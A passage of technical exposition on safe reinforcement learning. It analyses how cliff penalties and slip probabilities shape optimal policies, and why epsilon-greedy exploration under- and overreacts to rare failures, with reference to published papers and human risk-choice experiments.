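### How much slip moves the route

Sutton and Barto described the best policy for an exploring agent by imagining this same slippery grid. The earlier break-even estimates therefore apply with σ in place of ε, and the best policy leaves the edge when L exceeds about 0.8/σ − 5.

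| Slip probability σ | Penalty at which the best policy leaves the edge |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | about 75 |
| 0.001 | about 800 |

With the textbook penalty of 100, Q-learning should leave the edge once the grid replaces more than about one move in 130.

SARSA responds to both slips and exploration. With σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, a move is random with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9%, and SARSA leaves the edge at a penalty of about 2. At L = 50, SARSA would leave the edge but Q-learning would stay on it. At L = 100, both would leave.

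The penalty needed also depends on the kind of slip. If a slip always sends the agent to one side of its intended direction, half of the slips along the edge go over the cliff instead of a quarter. At σ = 0.01, this lowers it from about 75 to about 35.

On slippery ground, an agent can still fall after it stops exploring. At σ = 0.1, a trained agent that never explores has the same average return on each route as the exploring agent did at ε = 0.1. It also still sometimes falls from the start cell, whatever the penalty, so even the safest policy's chance of falling may be well above zero.

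### A cliff that ends the episode

In the textbook grid, an agent that falls still has to walk to the goal afterwards. If a fall instead ends the episode, the agent avoids the rest of the walk. When the ground isn't slippery, jumping off from the start gives a total reward of −L, where L is the cliff penalty, and walking to the goal gives −13, so jumping is the best policy whenever L is below 13. With L = 10, Q-learning would learn to step off the cliff on its first move.

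The threshold depends on the distance to the goal, so the same agent placed in X, seven moves away, would walk. In the five-cell grid, where falls also ended the episode, any penalty above 2 was enough, and the grid used 10. A reward for reaching the goal would also discourage jumping, because the agent would lose it by falling.

The thresholds for this version follow from the earlier ones. When a fall sends the agent back to the start, the total penalty is L plus the expected penalty accumulated from the start to the goal. A cliff that ends the episode leads to the same best policy if its penalty equals that total. Without slips, the second term is 13. At σ = 0.1 it is larger, because slips waste moves and cause further falls.

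| Penalty when a fall ends the episode, σ = 0.1 | Best policy from the start |
|---|---|
| Below about 16 | Jump |
| About 16 to 20 | Edge route |
| About 20 to 290 | Middle route |
| Above about 290 | Top route |

A penalty can be too small to stop the agent from falling on purpose or to steer it away from a route where it often falls by accident.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that rules out both. They consider undiscounted problems in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state.

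Their simplest example, the chain-walk, has four states. The agent starts in s0. State s1, one step away, is unsafe. The goal, s3, is two steps away through s2. From s0, action a1 is meant to move the agent to s2 and action a2 to s1, but with probability σ the agent moves to the other state instead. From s2, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − σ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1.

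With σ = 0, the agent receives a total penalty of 2 for going to the goal and L for entering s1. If L is below 2, the agent chooses to end in the unsafe state.

To extend this to larger problems, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define two quantities. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, they take the largest difference, over all states, between the two policies' probabilities of ending safely. C is the smallest of these differences.

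The Minmax penalty, written as a reward, is then

min { R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C },

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. The reasoning is that a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards, while it raises the chance of paying the penalty by at least C. A penalty larger than the ratio of the two outweighs any possible gain.

In the chain-walk, R_min = −1 and R_max = 0, which is the reward for remaining in an end state. For σ below 0.5, D = 2 and C = 1 − 2σ, so the formula gives a penalty of 2/(1 − 2σ).

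### Is the bound exact?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state in a theorem that any penalty larger than the one given by the formula makes the optimal policy safe, and any smaller one makes it unsafe, whatever the task rewards. The claim about smaller penalties is false in their own example.

Both actions in s0 lead to either s1 or s2, only with different probabilities. The agent should therefore aim for s2 whenever finishing from there costs less than L. Reaching s2 takes one step, and getting from s2 to the goal takes 1/(1 − σ) steps on average, so the true break-even penalty is

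1 + 1/(1 − σ) = (2 − σ)/(1 − σ).

| σ | Penalty from the formula | True break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.67 |

The bound is sufficient here but not necessary. At σ = 0.25, for example, the formula gives 4, but a penalty of 3 already makes the safe policy optimal, because the average loss is 2.5 for a1 and 2.83 for a2. As σ approaches 0.5, the formula's value grows without limit while the true threshold approaches 3.

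*ROSARL* provides some evidence of this. In its experiments, a smaller penalty based on 1/C alone, without the diameter, still gave safe policies when σ was near 0.5. The break-even calculation predicts this result, which the paper describes as perhaps unexpected. At σ = 0.4, 1/C is 5, which is half the formula's penalty and still almost twice what the agent needs.

The definition of controllability also fails when two different policies are equally safe from every state, because their difference is zero, so C is zero and the formula is undefined. This happens in the chain-walk, where the choice of action in s2 has no effect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid it there by counting only the two policies that differ in s0, but the general definition has no such exception. On the cliff grid, a policy that walks along the edge and one that takes the middle route can both reach the goal from every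 cell, so C is again zero. The natural fix is to compare only policies that differ in safety. When the ground isn't slippery, this gives C = 1, the value the researchers assign to deterministic tasks.

With that repair, the formula gives a penalty that works on the episode-ending cliff but is higher than necessary. The longest path under a deterministic policy visits all 37 cells outside the cliff and the goal, so D = 37 and the formula gives a penalty of 37, while the true threshold is 13. The calculation depends on taking R_max as 0, as in the chain-walk. Every move on this grid gives −1, and setting R_max to −1 would reduce the formula's penalty to 1, at which the agent would jump off the cliff.

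On slippery ground the overshoot would be far worse. Two policies that differ in one cell of the top row can have almost the same chance of falling, which makes C very small even after the repair. Under some policies the agent also wanders for a very long time before a run of slips ends the episode, which makes D very large.

*ROSARL*, a later workshop poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), no longer presents the formula as exact. It uses diameter and controllability to bound the Minmax reward from below and above, and adds a theorem that estimating the exact value is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in general. This version fits the chain-walk calculation much better.

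### Letting the agent set its own penalty

Computing D and C requires comparing every policy, which is impractical even on a modest grid. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent track the highest and lowest state values it has estimated. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest estimate minus the highest, or with the worst reward it has seen if that is lower. This approximates (R_min − R_max) × D and treats C as 1.

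The rule works on the episode-ending cliff with firm ground. Suppose the grid itself gives only −1 for a fall. The agent starts with a penalty far below 13 and at first learns to jump. But the top left corner is three moves from a cell where the agent can jump, so the corner's value is 3 lower than the value of jumping immediately. This widens the gap between the highest and lowest values and raises the penalty, which lowers the corner's value again. The cycle stops once walking to the goal is the better choice. If the agent keeps visiting the corner, the penalty settles at 14, the number of moves from there to the goal, which is just enough to stop the agent jumping from the start.

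The researchers tested the rule on Lava Gridworld, a small grid where the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal while avoiding a lava cell. A random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.25. The goal gave a reward of +1 and each step gave −0.1. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, with ε and α both at 0.1, and averaged the results over 70 runs. They compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5.

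Small fixed penalties produced policies that ended early in the lava, and large ones took longer to converge. The learned penalty balanced these two problems well. The update rule probably explains part of the slower convergence. With α = 0.1, an entry that starts at zero needs about 22 updates to come within 0.1 of a target of −1, and about 37 for a target of −5. A larger penalty also makes each slip into the lava shift the estimates further.

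The researchers then compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. On more slippery ground, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. This is direct evidence that Q-learning responds to danger in the environment, although it comes from one small grid. The failure rate still rose with the slip probability, because the agent started next to the lava.

The method also worked on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with collisions ending the episode. Over 10 runs, it collided much less often than three standard methods, two of which place explicit limits on unsafe behavior, but it earned less reward. In a version where the robot could continue after a collision, it collided less but struggled to do the task. The theory doesn't cover that version because it assumes that unsafe states end the episode. The theory also treats all unsafe states as equally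 bad.

The most recent version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the learned penalty. It presents the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values as a simple rule for setting the penalty that works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Thresholds that assume firm ground

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) also proves that a large enough penalty works, but under different assumptions: deterministic systems, bounded rewards and discounting. Once the penalty reaches some finite size, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where some policy can avoid it forever, and still earns as much as any safe policy can.

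Their result explains why raising the penalty from 100 to a million doesn't harm the best policy on a cliff with firm ground. It doesn't apply to slippery ground, where a long enough run of slips can take the agent over the edge from any cell, so no policy is certain to avoid failure. There, a larger penalty can keep changing the best policy, as it does at 20 and again at 290.

Massiani and colleagues say the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. They still recommend keeping a sufficient penalty as small as possible, because in practice a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

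Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, do give a number. They also assume deterministic moves and discounting, and add that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within H steps. A speeding car that can no longer stop before hitting a pedestrian is in such a state. In their setup, the agent remains in the failure state forever and receives −K at every step. It always prefers safe actions if

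K > (R_max − R_min)/γ^H − R_max.

The proof compares two extreme cases. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most R_max per step for H steps and then −K per step forever. After a safe action, it can earn at least R_min per step forever. The condition makes the safe total larger. A longer delay before failure requires a larger penalty, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

On the cliff grid, failure is immediate, so H = 1. With γ = 0.99, R_min = −1 and R_max = 0, the condition is K > 1.01. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 100 when it jumps. The discounted step penalties for walking 13 steps total only about 12.2, so a single penalty just above that would be enough. The guarantee is loose because it allows for a safe agent that earns −1 forever, while this one can reach the goal.

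Thomas and colleagues note that determinism makes safety "essentially trivial" in problems small enough to solve with a table. They focus on robots with continuous states, which have to predict several steps ahead to avoid states they can't recover from.

### Caution and gambling without a taste for either

An agent that only maximizes its average return can look risk-averse near a hazard, as SARSA did on the cliff, but the same objective can also lead an agent to gamble.

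Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies this on a line of states numbered by their distance from a catastrophe at zero. A safe action moves the agent by a fixed amount. A risky action moves it up by one amount with some probability and otherwise down by another. The reward equals the intended change in position, and reaching zero or below ends the episode with a penalty. The main examples use a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

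In one example, the safe action gains 1 point, while the risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would always take it. The optimal policy instead takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would be fatal. There, the later gains that the agent can collect by surviving outweigh the risky action's higher immediate average.

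The pattern reverses when every action loses on average. In another example, the safe action always loses 16. The risky action gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The penalty for catastrophe is 100,000. In the 16 states nearest zero, the optimal policy takes the risky action, even though the safe action loses less on average.

At state 10, for instance, the safe action leads straight to catastrophe and has a value of about −95,000 after discounting. The gamble has a value of at least −90,000, because it offers a 40% chance of moving up to state 40, where the agent can survive at least two more moves. The agent can't avoid catastrophe forever, but discounting makes a later one count for less. A large penalty can therefore make an agent more willing to take a risk, as it does here, because only the gamble can delay the penalty. In all 69 settings of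 this declining kind that Chen tested, the optimal policy gambled next to the catastrophe.

These reversals resemble the pattern described by Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose. In that theory, losses also weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains. Chen finds a similar asymmetry in the optimal values of an agent that has no such preference.

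The case of equal-sized wins and losses shows where the asymmetry comes from. Far from the catastrophe, the possibility of eventual ruin lowers the value of a state by an amount that shrinks steadily with distance. Suppose each win multiplies this amount by z, a number below 1, and each loss multiplies it by 1/z. A loss then lowers the value by 1/z times as much as a win raises it. If w is the probability of winning, z solves

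γ [ w z + (1 − w)/z ] = 1.

With w = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, z is about 0.47, so a loss changes the value 2.14 times as much as a win. The penalty doesn't appear in this equation, and varying it across 12 settings had no effect on the ratio. Chen cautions that the ratio describes the optimal values and doesn't estimate the psychological quantity. Chen also doesn't claim that the model explains human behavior.

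Chen also trained a tabular Q-learning agent on the two main examples, for 500,000 episodes each, with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.01. The learned state values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in the growing case and 1.00 in the declining case, and the regions of caution and gambling both appeared. The correlations alone are fairly weak evidence about the policy, since two sets of values can be highly correlated and still rank the actions differently in some states. The training also made danger unusually easy to learn about, because each episode began in a random state and the agent sometimes started right beside the catastrophe, without having to get there by exploring.

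## Why epsilon-greedy exploration misses rare failures, and overreacts to the ones it sees

An agent that slips on one move in ten falls often enough to learn quickly that the edge is dangerous. If a hazard causes a failure only once in a thousand crossings, the agent may train for a long time without seeing one, and until it does, even a very large penalty has no effect on its Q-table.

Suppose the agent comes to a junction where one move leads onto a shortcut, another leads onto a detour, and the other two directions are walls. The goal is four moves away by the shortcut and six by the detour, and each move gives the usual reward of −1. Each crossing of the shortcut fails with probability p = 0.001. A failure subtracts L = 10,000 points, after which the agent continues to the goal.

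Failures subtract an average of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points per crossing, and the shortcut saves only 2. The true action values are therefore −14 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, so the agent should take the detour. The agent uses Q-learning with ε = 0.1, and each decision at the junction counts as one pass. It takes the shortcut on 92.5% of passes while it rates the shortcut higher, and still takes it on 2.5% of passes, by exploring, while it rates the detour higher.

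### Three causes of scarce evidence

An epsilon-greedy agent may seldom reach the hazard. The shortcut is one move off the detour, but suppose a hazard lies three moves off the agent's usual route and the greedy action in each cell on the way leads back. The agent then reaches it only by drawing three particular random moves in a row. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.025³, or about 1 in 64,000 per attempt. At ε = 0.01, it is 1 in 64 million. Sutton and Barto point out that epsilon-greedy tries non-greedy actions with no preference for those it knows least about. Directed exploration, which favors little-tried actions, would reach the hazard much sooner.

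The hazard may also rarely cause a failure when the agent reaches it. More exploration gives the agent more crossings, but the chance of failure on each one stays at p = 0.001. Importance sampling in a simulator can help here by making failures more frequent and then correcting for the change.

Finally, the data dry up as the agent learns. Once it prefers the detour, it crosses the shortcut 37 times less often than before. If ε shrinks as well, crossings almost stop. Under the schedule ε = c/n, which Singh and colleagues showed is slow enough for SARSA to converge, the expected number of exploratory crossings in n passes is

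(c/4) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

Even with c close to 1, a million passes give fewer than four crossings. The agent tries the shortcut infinitely often in the limit, as the proof requires, but this doesn't help in a training run of realistic length.

To see a rare failure, an agent must first reach the hazard and then be there when it fails, so the two small probabilities multiply. At ε = 0.1, a hazard three moves off the route that fails once in a thousand visits produces about one failure in 64 million attempts. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) treats coverage, or how the data were obtained, as one of the main factors that determine how much data an agent needs before its policy can be guaranteed. If an agent learns from fixed records that include none of the states a better policy would visit, no amount of such records guarantees an improvement without further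 assumptions. An epsilon-greedy agent can collect new data, but it does so very slowly near a rare hazard.

### Before the first failure

The chance of seeing no failure in n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Crossings | Chance of no failure at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,300 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Until the first failure, every crossing has a return of −4, so the estimate settles at that value, which is 10 points too high. An agent that also tracked how much its returns vary would find no variation in these crossings and might rate the shortcut as the safest route on the grid.

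If someone stopped training after 500 crossings, about six agents in ten would have seen no failures and would have a greedy policy that used the shortcut. Once deployed, each of these agents would fail about once per thousand crossings. An agent needs about 3,000 training crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### The agent forgets and goes back

If a failure then happens, an update with step size α = 0.1 lowers the estimate by a tenth of 10,000, from −4 to −1,004. The true value is −14, so the estimate goes from 10 points too high to 990 points too low, and the agent switches to the detour.

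From then on, the agent crosses the shortcut only when it explores. Each crossing without a failure removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n of them the estimate is −4 − 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ. The estimate rises above the detour's −6 when n reaches 59. The agent explores the shortcut on 2.5% of passes, so 59 crossings take about 2,400 passes. It then returns to the shortcut for about another 1,080 passes, until the next failure.

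This cycle repeats for as long as α and ε stay fixed. The agent prefers the shortcut on roughly 31% of passes, so if training stops at a random moment, there is about a 31% chance that the greedy policy uses it. The agent fails about once every 3,400 passes, compared with about once every 40,000 for an agent that always preferred the detour.

Raising the penalty does little to break the cycle. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of L, ignoring the small chance of another failure during recovery.

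| Penalty L | Better route | Clean crossings before the agent returns | Share of passes on which it prefers the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Shortcut | 38 | 58% |
| 2,000 | Equal | 44 | 62% |
| 10,000 | Detour | 59 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | Detour | 103 | 79% |

The agent should avoid the shortcut as rarely as exploration allows in the first row and as often as it allows in the last. Instead, a thousandfold increase in the penalty raises the share of the time it avoids the shortcut from 58% to 79%. The error shrinks by a constant factor at each clean crossing, so the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of L. At L = 1,000, where the shortcut is the better route, the same rule makes the agent avoid it more than half the time.

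### Averaging every crossing

Sutton and Barto show that a constant step size α produces a recency-weighted average, in which a result from n crossings ago has weight α(1 − α)ⁿ. At α = 0.1, the latest crossing has a weight of 0.1, and one from 59 crossings earlier has a weight of about 0.0002. The alternative is a plain average of all the results so far, which uses a step size of 1/k on the kth crossing.

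If the first failure comes at crossing 1,000, a plain average lowers the estimate by 10,000/1,000 = 10 points, to −14. The agent would prefer the shortcut again only if the average failure cost fell below 2, which would take 5,000 crossings with only one failure. The chance that the next 4,000 crossings all pass without a failure is about 2%, and with a crossing on 2.5% of passes, they would take 160,000 passes. Averaging therefore nearly always stops the cycle.

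Averaging doesn't help before the first failure, when both methods give −4. It can also make an overreaction last longer. In the version with L = 1,000, where the shortcut is worth using, an early first failure at crossing 100 brings the average penalty to 10 per crossing. That average drops below 2 only after another 400 crossings without a failure, or about 16,000 passes. With α = 0.1, the agent would have returned to the shortcut after about 1,500 passes.

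Plain averages also give too much weight to old targets in most problems, because the target for a table entry changes during training. It includes the estimated values of later states, which change as the agent learns. Sutton and Barto say that step sizes which satisfy the convergence conditions are common in theory but seldom used in applications, because they often lead to slow convergence or need a lot of tuning.

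With a constant step size of α = 0.001, each failure lowers the estimate by about 10 points. After several thousand crossings, the estimate varies around −14 with a standard deviation of about 7, so it still occasionally rises above −6. The agent avoids the shortcut reliably only if the step size is well below p, but a step size that small makes it learn everything else slowly.

### Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

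The problem gets worse when the agent has several risky options. Suppose the junction has ten shortcuts, each with the same p and L as before, and the agent has crossed each one 500 times. Each has a 61% chance of having had no failures, so it is almost certain that at least one has never failed. Even after 2,300 crossings of each, the chance that at least one has never failed is about 65%.

An agent that picks the shortcut with the highest estimate will pick one it hasn't seen fail, because shortcuts that have failed have low estimates. Q-learning also uses the maximum in its updates, which ignores those low estimates, so it values the junction at −4 instead of −6 and passes this value back to the cells before it.

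This is an example of maximization bias, in which the highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the highest true value. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with ordinary noise. Their agent chooses between ending the episode with a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1. Moving there is always a mistake, but at first Q-learning strongly favors it because some of those actions look good by luck. Even after long training, with ε and α both at 0.1, it makes the mistake about 5% more often than it should. SARSA has the same bias, since its agent also usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

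Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two tables and updating one of them, chosen at random, on each step. It uses one table to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value, so a lucky result that makes an action look best doesn't also inflate its value. In Sutton and Barto's example, this seems to eliminate the harm.

Double Q-learning would help less with the shortcuts. Suppose each table averages 250 separate crossings of every shortcut, and the agent uses the first table to pick a shortcut with no recorded failures. The second table's estimate for that shortcut is correct on average, at −14, but there is a 78% chance that its crossings include no failure either, which makes its estimate −4 as well. Otherwise the estimate is −44 or lower. Double Q-learning removes the bias from selecting the luckiest estimate, but most agents would still overvalue the shortcut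 because neither table includes a failure.

### Epsilon-greedy can also prefer the safer action

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Their agent repeatedly chooses between the same few actions and estimates the value of each as the plain average of its rewards. In their simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, but epsilon-greedy ends up choosing the safe one almost every time.

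Their theorem has three conditions:

- ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite.
- One action always pays the same amount, and no other action has a higher mean.
- The rewards of every other action have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean.

The agent then chooses the fixed-reward action with probability approaching 1. It has no built-in preference for low variance and processes every reward the same way.

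The bias comes from how often the agent samples the risky action. If the safe action gives a reward of 0, the agent prefers the risky action while the running total of that action's rewards is above 0, so the total changes on nearly every round. Once the total is below 0, it changes only when the agent explores. A positive total therefore soon falls below 0 and then tends to stay there.

The chance that such a total stays above zero for n draws is about 1/√(πn), or 1.8% for 1,000 draws. While the total is negative, an agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 makes only about 50 draws in 1,000 rounds, and the chance that the total stays below zero for 50 draws is about 8%. A smaller ε makes these draws rarer and the imbalance larger.

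The proof needs symmetry only for the square-root formula, and the result also holds for the lever that pays 1 or −1. In simulations, the agent still preferred the safe action when the risky one had an exponential distribution, which isn't symmetric. When every action was risky to some degree, it preferred the least variable one, though not exclusively. It also favored a safe reward of 0 over a risky action with a mean of 0.1 for a long time, but this preference ends once the agent learns which mean is higher.

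Haupt and Narayanan were mainly concerned with fairness. A lender's algorithm might reject applicants from a group with more variable credit histories, even if the group repays as reliably on average as others. A later version, *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), applies the argument to recommendation systems, where noisy signals about a product can make the system less likely to recommend it.

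### How both effects occur in one agent

When failures are rare, the shortcut's outcomes are highly asymmetric, since 999 crossings in 1,000 do better than average. The exponential rewards in the simulations are skewed the other way, with many below-average results and a few very good ones. The theorem and that simulation therefore don't cover the shortcut directly, but the sampling mechanism still applies to it.

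To compare the effects fairly, we can set L to 2,000, so that failures subtract 2 points per crossing on average and the two routes are equally good. Suppose the agent uses plain averages and sees its first failure at crossing 693, by which point half of all agents would have seen one. Until then, the shortcut looks 2 points better than the detour, and the agent makes the 693 crossings in about 750 passes. The failure lowers the estimate to about −6.9. The agent then needs 307 crossings without a failure to bring the estimate back to −6, which takes about 12,300 passes.

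So the agent's estimate is too high for 750 passes and then, unless another failure occurs, too low for 12,300. A short training run will mostly show the overestimate. Over a long run, the agent spends far more time with the underestimate, as in Haupt and Narayanan's theorem.

The forget-and-return cycle has the same imbalance. With L = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the estimate averages −14 over all crossings, which is exactly right. Its average over all passes is about −120, because when the estimate is low, the agent waits about 40 passes between crossings.

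### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan propose two ways to make epsilon-greedy neutral between actions with equal means. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability the agent had of choosing that action at the time. At the junction, a reward from an exploratory crossing would be multiplied by about 6.3, and one from a greedy crossing by 1.04. The running total then changes less often but by larger amounts when it is below zero than when it is above, so its variance per round is the same on both sides.

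They proved that this works for two actions with a mean reward of zero, one of which has a fixed reward, if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. In simulations it failed when ε shrank faster or when they added a third, worse action. Dividing by the full probability makes the estimates unbiased, but it overcorrected and made the agent prefer risk.

The zero-mean condition matters in gridworlds because most rewards there are negative. Multiplying a return of −4 by 6.3 makes the less-used action look worse, so the agent would use it even less. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to subtract a baseline, such as the value of the detour, before multiplying.

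The other correction adds a bonus to each estimate:

ρ √(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and ρ sets the size of the bonus. An action that the agent has neglected gains a larger bonus until the agent tries it again. With ρ large enough, this gives neutrality between any number of actions with equal means. A value of 2 worked in the simulations, and 0.02 was too small.

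Those simulations used rewards between about −1 and 1. A bonus of that size would be too small to offset a drop of 1,000 points. If ρ were scaled up to 10,000 to match the penalty, the bonus would not fall below the 8-point difference between the routes until the agent had tried the shortcut more than 20 million times and failed on about 20,000 of those attempts. The correction makes sense for a lender that has been too quick to reject good applicants, but near a cliff it would reduce the agent's excessive caution by making it fall more often.

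### The hot stove effect

Two decades earlier, the organizational researchers Denrell and March (2001) had described the same sampling problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. People and organizations repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they rarely discover that an option was better than it first looked. This biases them against risky and unfamiliar options.

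Sutton and Barto tested a purely greedy agent, which never explores, on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each. It found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its early samples of that action were disappointing and it never went back.

Epsilon-greedy agents do return to actions that turned out badly, but this only weakens the bias. Denrell (2020) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a bad result reduces later sampling without stopping it. In one example, a learner draws two values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

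If the first two draws average +1, the ten new draws pull the expected final average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the one new draw only brings the expected final average up to −2/3, or −0.67. Denrell proved that the average is biased downward for any distribution if better early results always lead to larger later samples. The same holds for constant-step updates that start from an unbiased estimate.

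This is consistent with 61% of agents seeing no failure in 500 crossings. Suppose 1,000 agents each cross the original shortcut 500 times, with L = 10,000. About 606 see no failure and estimate its expected penalty at 0, while the other 394 estimate it at 20 or more. Most agents underestimate the penalty, but the average estimate is 10, which is correct.

Suppose each agent makes another 1,000 passes, in which those that haven't seen a failure cross 925 more times and the others cross 25 more times. Many agents in the first group now see a failure and correct their estimates, while those in the second learn almost nothing new. The average estimated cost rises to about 13.6, although 24% of the agents still haven't seen a failure. The agents can therefore overestimate a rare danger on average while many of them haven't learned that it exists.

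Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, because the learner keeps sampling an option for longer after a bad result. But the learner also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

### People who learn from experience

People who learn about risks by sampling them also tend to give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the probabilities. The others pressed two unlabeled buttons to draw outcomes as often as they liked, then chose one button for a real payoff.

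One problem, which closely resembles the shortcut, offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, so the gamble was slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled it. Among the samplers, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less than 10% of the time chose the gamble, as did 6 of the other 13. These groups are small, but the overall pattern was similar across the six problems.

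The students typically made 15 draws per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected. Small samples make this likely. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about 392 will see it fewer than the expected two times, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more often. The students also gave more weight to recent draws, as an agent with a constant step size does. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

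*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) supports the finding with a much larger review, covering 80 datasets on choices from experience. When one option was certain and the other risky, choices made after reading a description and after sampling differed by about 20 percentage points, and the difference grew as the rare event became rarer. Small samples were the largest cause. When people decided how much to sample, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of trials. But some of the difference remained even when the samples matched the true probabilities, so missing data can't fully explain it in people.

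In these experiments, samples didn't affect people's earnings, so a bad draw gave them little reason to stop. Every reward an epsilon-greedy agent receives while sampling counts toward its return. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested people under conditions like the agent's. Forty-two students chose 400 times between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, and saw only the result of the option they had picked. Small samples should make the gamble look too good, because its rare outcome is the bad one, but the hot stove effect should make people abandon it after a few zeros.

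The students chose the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev with the same payoffs. Fujikawa concluded that the two effects roughly canceled out. The two experiments used different groups of students, so comparing them gives weak evidence about the size of either effect. Individual students also varied widely around the 48% average. Eight took the gamble in fewer than 4% of rounds, and five took it in more than 90%.

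## Making rare failures frequent in a simulator

The shortcut fails once in a thousand crossings, but a designer can use importance sampling to make it fail much more often in a simulator and then correct the results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses this technique to evaluate policies.

Ordinary sampling is slow when most of the loss comes from a rare event. With L = 10,000, the return from one crossing of the shortcut has a standard deviation of about 316 points. Estimating the mean return of −14 to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, takes about 384,000 crossings. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, a master's thesis (Frank, 2009), derives the general rule that estimating a small probability p to within 10% takes about 384/p samples, or 384 million for a one-in-a-million event.

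### Weighting each result

Suppose the simulator makes half of all crossings fail. Each result then gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated one:

- Failed crossing: weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, weighted return 0.002 × (−10,004) = −20.008
- Clean crossing: weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, weighted return 1.998 × (−4) = −7.992

The two weighted returns average −14, the correct value. They are only 12 points apart, so about 140 crossings give the same accuracy as 384,000 did before.

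To apply this to a whole grid or network, Frank and colleagues split the environment's behavior in two. The probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a is

P(s′|s,a) = (1 − p) f(s′|s,a) + p g(s′|s).

Here f describes ordinary moves and g describes what happens in a rare event. The probability p can vary from state to state, but neither p nor g depends on the action. Rare events lead to a set of states that ordinary moves never reach. These states must also have a large effect on the value of at least one state, so an unusual but harmless event doesn't count.

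The simulator replaces p with a chosen rate q and leaves f and g alone. The weight w is therefore p/q after a rare event and (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise. The learner keeps one estimate, V(s), for each state under a fixed policy, and corrects it after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ w (r + γ V(s′)) − V(s) ].

With w = 1, this is ordinary temporal-difference learning, which resembles SARSA but stores values for states instead of state-action pairs.

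### Choosing the simulated failure rate

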